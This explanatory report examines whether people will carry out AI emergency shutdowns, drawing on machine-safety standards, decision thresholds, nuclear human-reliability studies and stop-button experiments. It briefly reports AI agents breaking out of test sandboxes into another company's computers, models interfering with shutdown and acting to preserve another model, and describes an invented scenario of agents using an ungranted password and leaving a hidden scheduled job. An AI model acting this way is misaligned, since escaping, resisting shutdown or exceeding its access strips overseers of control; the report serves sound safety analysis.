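# Will people use an AI emergency shutdown when a crisis comes?

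## What it takes to stop an AI system

An AI emergency shutdown means quickly halting an artificial intelligence system because it is dangerous or may soon become so. It is like pressing the red button on a factory machine before the machine injures someone. AI companies have a greater need for emergency shutdowns now that their systems not only answer questions but also write and run software, send messages and log in to other computers, often for hours with nobody watching each step. In July 2026, AI systems being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

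AI has no single off switch because powerful systems run across many computers at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a risky technology requires an institutional practice as well as a device, because somebody must decide who may stop what, and on what evidence.

A shutdown can protect people only if the control works, the AI doesn't defeat it, and people use it in time. In some tests, models have interfered with shutdown. All seven models in a study from two University of California campuses acted to preserve another model, as Rogelberg reported in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026). This report is about whether people will use the control in time, which would be uncertain even if every control worked and no AI resisted.

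Perez recounts an escalator accident at Davis station, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of the escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they show how much the response to the same hazard can vary.

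### Agents, runs, checkpoints and monitors

An AI model is the trained core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as text. An AI agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among those tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents to include those that delegate tasks to other agents and that work "with little to no human oversight".

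The model only produces output. If a user asks an agent to send an email, the model writes a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the email. Perez points out that this program is conventional software. People can therefore stop an agent by conventional means, such as cancelling its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection, even if the model keeps writing requests.

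A run is one training or testing job, often with many agents working at once. In training, developers adjust the model's weights to improve its performance, and in testing they measure what it can do. Agents in a run commonly work inside sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud.

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Anyone with access to a checkpoint can run it separately, so halting the training run doesn't stop a checkpoint that another team has already copied and is running elsewhere.

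A monitor is software, often another AI model, that watches a system and raises alerts. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes monitors that check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. The most serious alerts go to an on-call responder, who must answer at any hour.

### How much a stop halts

Stops range from very narrow to very wide, and each width leaves something running.

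| Width of the stop | What halts | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One session | A single conversation or task | The same agent's other sessions |
| One agent | Everything that agent is doing | Other agents, including those using the same model |
| One type of run | Every job of that type, such as one kind of test | The same models in other kinds of run |
| One model for all users | Every use of that model | Other models, including any that developers derived from it |
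| All training | Every job that is training a model | Finished models already in use |

A narrow stop causes little disruption, but whoever orders it has to know where the trouble is. Some commercial products let an operator choose how much to stop. According to Axios, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. OpenAI stopped one type of run on July 20, 2026, when it blocked all runs of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The block did not halt the models in other work, and OpenAI then shut down every job that used the family of research models involved.

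Sometimes the available controls force a company to shut down more than the danger requires, or at least more than the order requires. On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts.

Halting all training would affect even more of a company's research. In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

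Stops also differ in what happens afterwards. A pause halts a system that its owners expect to restart. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of one in which staff saw unwanted behaviour in an internal model, paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, so users still have a service. It works only if the earlier version doesn't have the fault, and it cannot recall an email the system has sent or restore a file it has deleted.

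Removing a model means taking it out of use with no plan to bring it back, but not necessarily deleting it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype behind much of the July incident, so the model still exists. A developer has even less control if it has published a model's weights for anyone to download, because it can close its own service but cannot control the copies on other people's computers.

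### Seven steps from danger to a lasting stop

A shutdown that people carry out takes seven steps, whatever its scope. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, decide to stop the system, have the authority to stop it, work the control, confirm that every copy has stopped, and keep them all stopped. A failure at any step can leave a dangerous system running. If each step went right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the shutdown would succeed less than half the time (0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48).

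In an invented case, a small AI company is testing a new model overnight. The run has 300 agents, each working in its own sandbox to repair faults in a piece of software. At 2:10 on Saturday morning, one agent logs in to the company's file server with a password nobody gave it.

Someone has to notice the problem. A monitor flags the login and sends an alert to the phone of Ines, the on-call responder. She has to wake up, read it and take it seriously, even though the eight alerts before it that night were false. The alert does not halt anything by itself. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* also separates detecting from stopping, with one policy that flags an agent's risky behaviour for a person to review and another that blocks the agent's access.

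*Diagnose.* Ines must work out what the alert means. A colleague may have left the password in the test files by mistake, or the agent may have gone looking for it. She opens the logs and finds that four other agents have used the same password within the hour. That makes an innocent explanation less likely. It also means that stopping the first agent wouldn't be enough, because the other four would still have access to the server.

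Ines now has to decide whether to stop the run, which has six hours left. Cancelling it would waste a night of computing, and the research team wants the results on Monday. She still cannot be certain that anything dangerous is happening. She could stop the run now, though the alarm might be false, or wait for better evidence while the agents keep working. People at AI companies have already faced this choice. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that stopping a test run was not required.

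*Have the authority.* Suppose Ines decides to stop another team's run. Her instructions allow her to restart servers but don't cover cancelling the run, so she rings the head of research, who is asleep. Ines lacks the authority to stop the run, meaning the recognised right to halt a system without asking anyone else first. This gap is common. Perez used two language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, either legal authority or technical capacity was missing. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly authority. People probably stop AI systems more often than the 80 per cent figure suggests, since a system halted before it does harm is less likely to enter such a database.

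Once a shutdown is approved, someone has to work the controls. The head of research answers at 2:50 and agrees. The control page offers Ines "pause" and "cancel", but neither disables the stolen password. She has to cancel the run, change the password and cut the sandboxes off from the network, in the right order and without accidentally stopping the payroll system. Real products can also require several manual steps. Okta, a company that manages logins, provides a kill switch for AI agents that never triggers automatically. To keep an agent from obtaining new access tokens (digital passes), an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server.

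Stopping an AI system requires confirming that every copy has stopped. At 3:05 the screen shows that the run has ended. But a second team's test, started on Friday from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, is still running on different machines. One of the 300 agents has also left a scheduled job on the file server that will copy files at dawn. Ines won't find either by looking at the run she cancelled. OpenAI had a similar problem after its July incident. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the affected family of models was shut down, but OpenAI identified another checkpoint with little traffic and shut it down on July 29.

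Stopping a system also means keeping it from restarting. At six o'clock the company's scheduling software, which restarts any interrupted job, starts the run again. To prevent this, Ines would have had to lock the checkpoint, block the test and leave clear instructions on who may lift the block and after what checks. OpenAI took similar measures when it moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

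Perez describes a railway disaster that shows how badly this last step can go. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, using both hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, derailed and killed 47 people.

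### The emergency stop in machine-safety standards

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which engineers cite as ISO 13850, sets requirements for the red emergency stop button on a machine. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard. The stop must be available at all times and override every other operation, but it must not disable protections such as the release of a trapped person. Once someone has pressed the button, the stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine, a test that Ines's scheduling software would fail.

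Each emergency stop button also has a "span of control", the section of machinery it controls, which designers set in advance. ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards and forbids designers from using it to replace them. The standard does not cover machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and distinguishes three ways of stopping. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes them. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts, which come to rest without further control. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has brought itself to a halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to a product manual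 from the manufacturer JVL, and the choice depends on an assessment of the machine's risks.

A controlled stop is allowed because cutting the power can itself do damage. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release heat, pressure or toxic gas that the running process contained, so trained operators must shut it down in a set order.

For software, the nearest thing to category 0 is killing an agent's program and network connection at once. This is fast, but it may leave a database half changed or lose the record of what the agent was doing. A controlled stop would block new actions, save the logs and a checkpoint, and then end the program. That leaves a misbehaving agent running a little longer, which matters if it can still act during the delay. Either way, tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent can survive the stop, as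 Perez notes, and somebody has to close each one.

ISO also requires designers to build an emergency stop so that people can decide to use it without thinking about the effects. Designers weigh those effects beforehand, when they choose how the machine will stop and how much of it, so a worker who sees a hand near the blade can just press the button. Ines had no such control, so she had to weigh a night's computing and a Monday deadline against a danger she could not measure, alone and half awake, while five agents were using a stolen password.

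## When stopping is worth its cost, and how often people can be expected to manage it

Ines doesn't have to be sure that the agents are dangerous before she stops them. She has to compare the cost of a stop with the harm it would probably prevent. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that stopping now would avert if it is, and C the cost of a needless stop, meaning a shutdown in response to a false alarm. If she carries on, the expected harm is p × H. If she stops, she pays C. Stopping is cheaper when

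p × H > C, which is the same as p > C/H.

The ratio C/H is the stop threshold, the probability of real danger above which stopping costs less than carrying on.

Suppose a needless stop wastes $2 million of computing and staff time, and a real escape by the agents would do $500 million of damage that a stop could still avert. The company should then stop the run if the chance of an escape is at least 2/500, which is 0.4 per cent, or 1 in 250. At exactly that threshold, 249 out of 250 stops would be needless.

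Nobody can reliably estimate H for an AI system, but even a large error in the estimate often doesn't change the decision. If the avoidable harm were only $50 million, the threshold would be 4 per cent, and if it were $5 billion, 0.04 per cent. A warning with a 10 per cent chance of being right would justify a stop in every case. H covers only harm that people can still prevent, so it shrinks once the agents have copied the files they were after. C includes any damage the stop does, which could be large if hospitals or banks depend on the system. A cheaper stop lowers the threshold. If Ines could pause the run for $100,000 and restart it without losing work, a 0.02 per cent chance of danger would be enough to justify pausing.

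### Waiting for better evidence

Ines can also read the logs before she decides. Waiting may spare her a needless stop, but a real danger does more harm in the meantime. Call that extra harm D, and suppose that the logs will settle the matter for certain. Waiting then saves C if the alarm is false and costs D if it is true, so it pays only while

p × D < (1 − p) × C.

Suppose the $500 million of damage would build up evenly over ten hours, at $50 million an hour. The more likely the danger is to be real, the less time Ines should spend investigating it. She can justify almost four hours if the chance is 1 per cent, about 22 minutes if it is 10 per cent, and a little over two minutes if it is 50 per cent.

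These limits are generous. Reading logs seldom settles a question for certain, and waiting is useless if no likely finding would change the decision. Harm also doesn't always build up evenly. If the agents could copy the model's weights to an outside computer in five minutes, most of the damage might happen during the time Ines had set aside for reading.

### Why most justified stops are needless

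Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous runs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would produce the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are real, or about 8 per cent. Harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

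Eight per cent is still about twenty times the 0.4 per cent threshold, so the company should stop every run that the monitor flags. This would cost about $2.2 billion over the 100,000 runs and avert $45 billion of harm. About 11 in 12 of the stops would be unnecessary, but all of them would be correct decisions on the evidence available at the time. The policy would still be worth its cost with a far worse monitor, as long as the monitor wrongly flagged less than about 22 per cent of harmless runs.

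The calculation can also favour carrying on. If fewer than about 1 run in 22,000 were dangerous, an alert from the same monitor would no longer raise the chance of danger to the threshold, and Ines would need further evidence before stopping. If H is very large, the rule is useless as a guide to alerts. With $20 billion at stake, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, roughly the chance of danger in a run that the monitor has *not* flagged. The company should then halt everything, or not start until it has better safeguards.

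### Who pays for a needless stop

The calculation so far includes costs and harms to everyone, but an AI company may count fewer of them. Part of the harm from an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 falls on outsiders. If outsiders would bear $400 million of the $500 million, a company that considered only its own losses would set its threshold at 2 per cent, five times as high as it should be.

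The person on call has her own threshold for stopping. Suppose a needless stop causes Ines one unit of trouble, in the form of an angry research team and a poor review. Failing to stop a real danger causes her only ten units, because she can share the blame with whoever designed the monitor. Her threshold is then 10 per cent, so she lets the run continue every time an alert has an 8 per cent chance of being real. To bring her threshold into line with society's by punishment alone, her employer would have to make a missed danger 250 times as painful for her as a needless stop. It would be easier to stop blaming her for needless stops, though someone who faced no consequences for them might halt runs too readily.

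Ines may not get credit even for a correct stop. Software engineer Steve Newman, in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* (2023), points out that when people prevent a disaster, there is nothing to show that they were right. If NASA had delayed the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, no explosion would have demonstrated the danger of launching in cold weather. He adds that a shutdown harms identifiable people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, while its benefit is a somewhat lower risk for everybody. Ines would therefore hear complaints about most of her eleven needless stops and possibly about the twelfth. A long run of false alarms may also lead her to take alerts less seriously, an effect researchers have studied in experiments on unreliable alarms.

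### Estimating how often people fail

Even a responder who wants to stop the system may fail to do it in time. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to estimate how often people fail at a task under given conditions, mainly for nuclear power plants. Their methods are called human reliability analysis. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a standard early reference, collects estimated error rates for tasks such as reading a gauge, setting a valve or following written instructions.

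*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to estimate the rate of human error. The analyst visits the plant, talks or walks through the job with the staff, and breaks it into separate actions. Each action gets a basic error rate, which the analyst adjusts for working conditions and for the influence of one mistake on the next. The last adjustment is for recovery, the chance that somebody catches the mistake before it matters. In an invented example, Ines has a 1 per cent chance of clicking "pause" when she means "cancel". A badly labelled screen doubles that to 2 per cent. If she catches three in four of these slips in time, the final figure is 0.5 per cent.

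Diagnosis has to be modeled differently, because how well people work out what is wrong depends heavily on how long they have. Bell and Swain refer analysts to models of correct diagnosis in the handbook's 1983 edition. A common approach uses a curve that shows the chance of a failed diagnosis falling as the available time grows. The analyst estimates how long the crew has in total, subtracts the time needed to carry out the response, and reads the chance of failure from the curve for the time left. A small disagreement about timing can therefore change the estimated chance of failure a great deal.

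Stress changes the figures too. Swain and Guttmann distinguish four levels of stress and place the optimum at the second, so a bored operator is a concern as well as a frightened one. The handbook's error rates assume qualified staff with at least six months in the job and, unless it states otherwise, optimum stress and no emergency. An analyst would need to adjust them for Ines, who was woken at two in the morning. Bell and Swain also acknowledge that data on interpretation and decision-making are scarce, so the estimates are weakest for the steps where Ines had most trouble.

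Multiplying the success rates of the seven steps gives the success rate of the whole shutdown. At 95 per cent for each step, instead of the 90 per cent assumed earlier, Ines would complete all seven about 70 per cent of the time. An unreliable shutdown is still worth attempting, because a 70 per cent chance of success lowers the average loss averted when the danger is real from $500 million to $350 million, which raises the stop threshold only from 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent.

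Multiplying the steps' chances of success is correct only if success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. In practice, failures often occur together. If Ines is too tired to read the alert properly, she is also more likely to overlook the second team's test. Suppose each step still goes right on 95 per cent of nights. The whole shutdown would succeed 95 per cent of the time if all the failures fell on the same nights, but only 65 per cent of the time if every failure fell on a different night. Swain and Guttmann give a chapter to this problem and grade the dependence between tasks at five levels, from zero to complete.

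### Predictions against real control-room crews

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) tested how accurate such estimates are. Nine teams of analysts used four methods of human reliability analysis to predict how often crews would fail in simulated nuclear accidents. The analysts visited the plant and interviewed its trainers, as they would for a real assessment. Four licensed crews from that plant then worked through the accidents in its training simulator, although a fault kept one crew out of the easiest accident. The group that judged the predictions summarised them before seeing the crews' results.

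| What the crew had to do | Time allowed | Crews that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reactor's coolant pumps and start a backup pump after the pump seals lost their cooling, amid alarms from an unrelated fault | About 7 to 9 minutes | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator and control the pressure while already handling another emergency | 40 minutes | 3 of 4 |
| Start emergency cooling after losing the normal water supply, with a gauge that misleadingly showed water flowing | 45 minutes | 0 of 4 |
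| Isolate a leaking steam generator, with no complications | 2 to 3 hours | 0 of 3 |

The pump task is the closest to an emergency shutdown. An electrical panel failed and set off a cascade of alarms, and soon afterwards the seals on the coolant pumps lost both of their cooling supplies. The fastest crew took four minutes to notice this, and the other three took six. They then acted quickly. Two crews stopped the pumps within a minute, one took slightly longer, and one took more than two minutes. All four crews stopped the pumps, three of them before the seals reached the temperature limit. But none started the backup pump, which the plant's procedures allow only below that limit. Some crew members suggested it, but their crews couldn't get through the instructions in time.

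Three of the four methods gave too low a chance of failure for this task. Several teams also underestimated the difficulty of isolating the leak during another emergency. Most teams put the tasks in roughly the right order, but their estimates for a given task commonly differed by a factor of 10 to 30, and by about 1,000 for the easiest. Four crews are too few to show which method is best, or even to establish the true failure rates, since no failures in three attempts is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.06 to 44 per cent.

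An earlier international study of fourteen crews had similar results. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), which covers both studies, reports "fairly systematic" underestimation of how difficult the hardest tasks were. The researchers had made those tasks harder than most that a risk assessment would include, and set stricter deadlines. When crews had to isolate a leak during another emergency, two of the three that missed the deadline still kept the relief valve from opening, so they succeeded in terms of what happened to the plant. The failure counts therefore overstate how often crews would let a real accident get worse, and are more useful for showing which conditions slow people down.

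Those conditions would be familiar to Ines. In the pump task, Forester and colleagues rated the situation's complexity and the crews' lack of training for it as the main causes of failure. The crews had practised losing the cooling only as part of a general power failure. They all coped with the misleading water gauge, a fault the plant had already had and trained for. The researchers did not count stress as a cause in any of the tasks, although a simulator cannot frighten people as a real accident would. Each crew also had several trained people in one room with written procedures, whereas an on-call responder at an AI company may be alone with a phone. A figure of 95 per cent per step looks optimistic for Ines's first real emergency.

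The international study also shows why analysts should be careful about multiplying the probabilities of successive failures. In one set of accidents, crews had to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry or, if they missed that deadline, within the next 25 minutes. The analysts assumed that missing the first deadline would not make a crew less likely to miss the second, and many assumed it would make a crew more likely to do so. None of the ten crews missed both. Those that missed the first deadline started the cooling soon afterward, when they had had more time and saw clearer signs of trouble. People who are late to shut down an AI might also act soon afterward, provided the harm is still avoidable by then.

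### Would anyone press the button?

Human reliability analysis deals with people who are trying to do their job. Bell and Swain assume that plant staff act in what they believe to be the plant's best interests. Newman is less confident that the people in charge of a dangerous AI would try to stop it, though he claims only that we "might not" press the button. He gives four reasons: those in control won't want to shut the AI down, doing so will anger everyone around them, they will put off the decision as long as possible, and the shutdown will be more complicated than pressing a button.

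As examples of reluctance, he cites the Challenger launch, which NASA's leaders declined to delay despite explicit warnings about the cold, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the mayor of New Orleans did not order a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived. He chose these cases because they ended in disaster. Launches that managers postponed and evacuations that mayors ordered early are less memorable, so the examples show that people sometimes hold back, but not how often.

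The nuclear crews are a counterexample. In all eleven simulated accidents in the American study, the crew decided to shut down the reactor, usually within a few minutes. They had been trained to do so, and nobody in the plant would have blamed them. Their decision was easier than one in an AI emergency would be, because a simulated shutdown loses no revenue, and in eight of the eleven cases an automatic system would soon have shut the reactor down anyway. Still, reluctance seems to depend on what an organisation expects of its staff, so Newman's first premise is too strong as a general rule.

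He has the most direct evidence for the premise about anger. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but gave way to pressure and took him back within days. Altman's removal would have ended a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion and from which senior employees stood to receive millions of dollars each.

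A reader who commented on the essay thinks Newman has this backwards. The reader says many people supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, and turned against it only when no reason emerged. The reader concludes that shutting down an AI would work as long as those responsible had a real reason. Newman's own account partly supports this. He lists the failure to give a compelling explanation among the board's mistakes, and quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who had concluded that the dispute was about control, not safety. The case is also a poor model for shutting down software because it involved removing a person whose colleagues wanted him back.

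The reply works for a stop that follows clear evidence of danger, but less well for the stops that the threshold requires. An 8 per cent chance that the danger is real is a good reason to halt a run, but it may not satisfy a customer whose service has gone down, and 11 times in 12 the investigation will find nothing. If people accept a shutdown only when those responsible can prove the danger, they are in effect demanding a threshold far above 0.4 per cent.

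Newman's example of delay is Artemis I, a NASA rocket that stayed on its launch pad during a hurricane in 2022. Moving it indoors would have set back the schedule, so the managers kept rereading the forecast until it was too late to move it. Waiting is sometimes reasonable, and at a 1 per cent chance of danger Ines could justify hours of it. It becomes a mistake when people keep extending the wait without reassessing the harm it risks, and a series of short delays, each easy to defend, uses up the time. Most of the nuclear crews' delay, however, came before they noticed the problem, so better alarms would have helped them more than a greater willingness to act.

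The fourth premise, that the shutdown itself will be complicated, is the best supported. Newman imagines an engineer trying to shut down GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The engineer would have to find every OpenAI service that used it, the copies that Microsoft ran separately, and any unlisted internal experiments. OpenAI overlooked a copy like this in July 2026. Companies also restart systems by accident. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release in 2016, because users had taught it to write offensive messages, and switched it back on by mistake a week later during testing.

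Newman concludes that shutdown is "an extremely questionable safety plan", even with good preparation. His conclusion follows from his premises as a warning against relying on shutdown alone, but it is not a reason to avoid attempting one. If an attempted shutdown had only a 30 per cent chance of success, the threshold in the earlier example would rise to 1.3 per cent, so an alert with an 8 per cent chance of being real would still justify the attempt.

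Newman proposes giving the decision to stop to an independent body, probably a government one, modeled on the range safety officer who can destroy a failed rocket in flight. Such an officer doesn't lose money or colleagues by stopping, so their private threshold should be closer to society's, although Newman expects even a government agency to come under pressure to leave a system running. He also wants rehearsals and unambiguous criteria for when to stop.

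Clear criteria would protect Ines from blame, because she could point to the rule, but they can also delay or prevent action. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes operators who waited for conditions to worsen until they met the exact wording of a procedure. In one of the international study's accidents, crews were instructed to start emergency cooling once the water in two of three steam generators fell below 12 per cent. Two of the three gauges had stuck just above 12 per cent while the real level was zero, so a crew that followed the rule exactly would never have started the cooling.

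## Experiments on whether people stop a machine or act on an alarm

Experiments outside nuclear control rooms have tested what people do when they are given a stop button or an unreliable alarm, or when the room they are in fills with smoke. Some measured whether people can respond in time, and others whether they choose to.

### How fast people can hit a stop button

In the 1980s several researchers timed how long people take to stop a factory robot that moves unexpectedly. People who program or repair a robot often stand within reach of its arm, holding a teach pendant, a portable control box with an emergency stop button. Beauchamp and Stobbe write in *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* that these jobs carry the greatest risk of an accident, and that the accidents have often involved an unexpected movement caused by an equipment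 fault or human error.

Safety standards limit the robot's speed during such work to give people time to react. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) compares an American limit of 25 centimetres a second with a Japanese one of 14. Only the Japanese limit seemed to come from an experiment. Its participants pressed a button to raise the robot's arm, but the arm moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. To allow for slower people, the researchers added two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. They assumed that a worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm. In 1.42 seconds the arm would travel about 20 centimetres at the Japanese limit, but more than 35 at the American one, far enough to hit the worker.

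Helander and colleagues then ran a small experiment of their own, in which nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move back and forth to a target 20 to 30 times per trial. Three times in each trial, at random, the arm went past the target, and the men had to hit an emergency button. They had practised on two such overruns beforehand. When the arm moved at 15 centimetres a second, they took about 0.4 seconds to stop it, and it overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres a second, they took only about 0.25 seconds because the faster movement was easier to see, but the arm was moving so much faster that it overran by 10.9 centimetres.

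Moving a hand to the button takes up little of this time. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured that movement separately. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 rested their fingers on a touch pad while they watched a robot work. When the robot made an erratic movement, they released the pad, which started the timer, and pressed the stop button. Collins tried two sizes of button in ten positions on the pendant, and the average reach took between 0.110 and 0.169 seconds. The fastest combination was a large button on the front, beside the other keys. Choosing the best size and position therefore saved at most 0.06 seconds, whereas the allowance for slow reactions in the Japanese experiment was almost 0.9 seconds.

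People find it harder to notice a robot's movement when they have something else to do. In *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot* (Beauchamp, 1989), five students and four industrial workers watched a robot while doing another task. The robot travelled further before they stopped it if the other task was more demanding, the light was dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Increasing the light above 100 lux, which is fairly dim for a workplace, made no difference. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 centimetres a second for robots without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the machine as soon as the operator lets go.

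In all these experiments, participants are told to watch for a fault. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) raises the possibility that a technician absorbed in a repair won't notice an unexpected movement, in which case reaction time is irrelevant. The paper argues that such research could justify automatic sensors that don't depend on the technician's attention. The same concern applies to a person supervising an AI agent while answering email, and the agent can do damage without any visible movement.

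### Why an operator might see the danger and not press

Helander and colleagues also proposed a model of the decision itself, based on signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a real signal from background noise. An operator sees a movement that could be either safe or dangerous. Let L be how many times likelier that movement would be from a dangerous arm than from a safe one. If correct decisions carry no reward of their own, the operator should press stop when

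L > ((1 − p)/p) × (C/H),

where p is the share of all movements that are dangerous, and C and H are as before. This is the stop threshold rearranged to show how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose 1 movement in 100 is dangerous and a missed danger costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop. The right-hand side is then about 0.1, so the operator should stop the robot even if the movement looks ten times more typical of a safe arm.

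People tend to set less extreme criteria than the formula recommends. The model represents this by moving the criterion towards 1, where an operator presses stop only if the movement looks more like a dangerous one than a safe one. An operator halfway between the recommended 0.1 and 1 would use a criterion of 0.55, and would ignore many faint signs of danger that justified a stop. When the correct criterion is above 1, the same tendency makes people too ready to stop. The correct criterion is about 4 in the earlier example of the AI company, where 1 run in 1,000 was dangerous. A dangerous run there is 90 times as likely to trigger an alert as a harmless one, so this tendency wouldn't keep Ines from stopping.

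Helander and colleagues warn that operators may demand too much evidence before stopping the robot if they expect a penalty for the trouble of restarting it, or feel pressure to "keep the line moving". Managers can change how much evidence operators demand through instructions and feedback, but making a dangerous movement easier to recognise takes training or a more conspicuous signal. The nine men in the experiment had no production line to keep moving, so their reaction times don't test the part of the model that concerns pressure from an employer.

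### Anaesthetists and the wrong gas

Stopping is harder when people must first work out what to stop. Hospitals pipe oxygen from a central supply to the anaesthetic machines in operating theatres, and each machine usually has a reserve cylinder. If the pipeline fails, the anaesthetist can open the cylinder, but if it is carrying the wrong gas, the anaesthetist must also disconnect the pipeline. The University of Florida's *Observations and Consequences of a Hypoxic O2 Pipeline Condition* explains that the ventilator and the emergency oxygen flush keep drawing gas from the pipeline while it is connected, even with the cylinder open.

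The machine's "failsafe" doesn't help, because it responds only to a loss of pressure and the wrong gas can arrive at normal pressure. If the machine has an oxygen analyser, the analyser will raise an alarm. Otherwise, the first warning is the patient's falling blood oxygen, which has many possible causes. This allegedly happened in New Haven, Connecticut, where staff may have attributed a patient's death on a Friday to old age. They found an oxygen line connected to a nitrous oxide outlet only after a younger patient died the following Tuesday.

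Weller, Merry and Warman (2007), in *Anaesthetists' management of oxygen pipeline failure*, observed how anaesthetists responded to a failure of the central oxygen supply in a simulated operating theatre, and concluded in their subtitle that there was "room for improvement". In *A simulation design for research evaluating safety innovations in anaesthesia*, ten anaesthetists gave twenty simulated anaesthetics, each interrupted by a cardiac arrest or an oxygen failure. Some also faced loud music, telephone calls, a demanding surgeon and a medical student's frequent questions. Observers counted an average of 11.3 errors per anaesthetic in the oxygen failures. That average includes errors of every kind, so we can't tell from it how many anaesthetists would have failed to cut off a bad supply.

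In one simulation, experimenters swapped the oxygen and nitrous oxide pipelines before ten pairs of third-year anaesthesia trainees began the exercise. Nine pairs noticed the low-oxygen alarm, but only three recognised the high-nitrous-oxide alarm, which pointed to the cause. The nitrous oxide alarm appeared only briefly, and the oxygen alarm dominated it until many trainees muted the sound. Nine of the ten pairs tried three or more other steps before they found a reliable way to give the patient oxygen.

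Seven pairs turned to the auxiliary oxygen flowmeter, an extra outlet on the machine. They treated it as an independent source, but it drew on the same pipeline and delivered more nitrous oxide. They had noticed the emergency and were trying to fix it, but this attempt delayed the remedy that would have worked. Ines could make the same mistake by moving the agents' work to a server she thinks is clean but that accepts the stolen password.

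People also find it hard to abandon a first explanation. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* tested anaesthetists on a computer program that displayed a patient, monitors and a choice of treatments. Sixty-three per cent fixed on one idea or failed to revise a plan when the signs no longer fitted it. Every experienced anaesthetist recognised a breathing tube in the wrong passage, but only 40 per cent of all participants diagnosed a severe allergic reaction. Experience helped with the familiar emergency, but even people with years of practice made serious errors elsewhere, and nobody yet has comparable experience of recognising a group of AI agents breaking out of its sandboxes.

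### Alarms that are usually false

Anaesthetists muted an alarm that was right, but an on-call responder at an AI company may have a monitor whose alarms are usually false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true, depending on the group.

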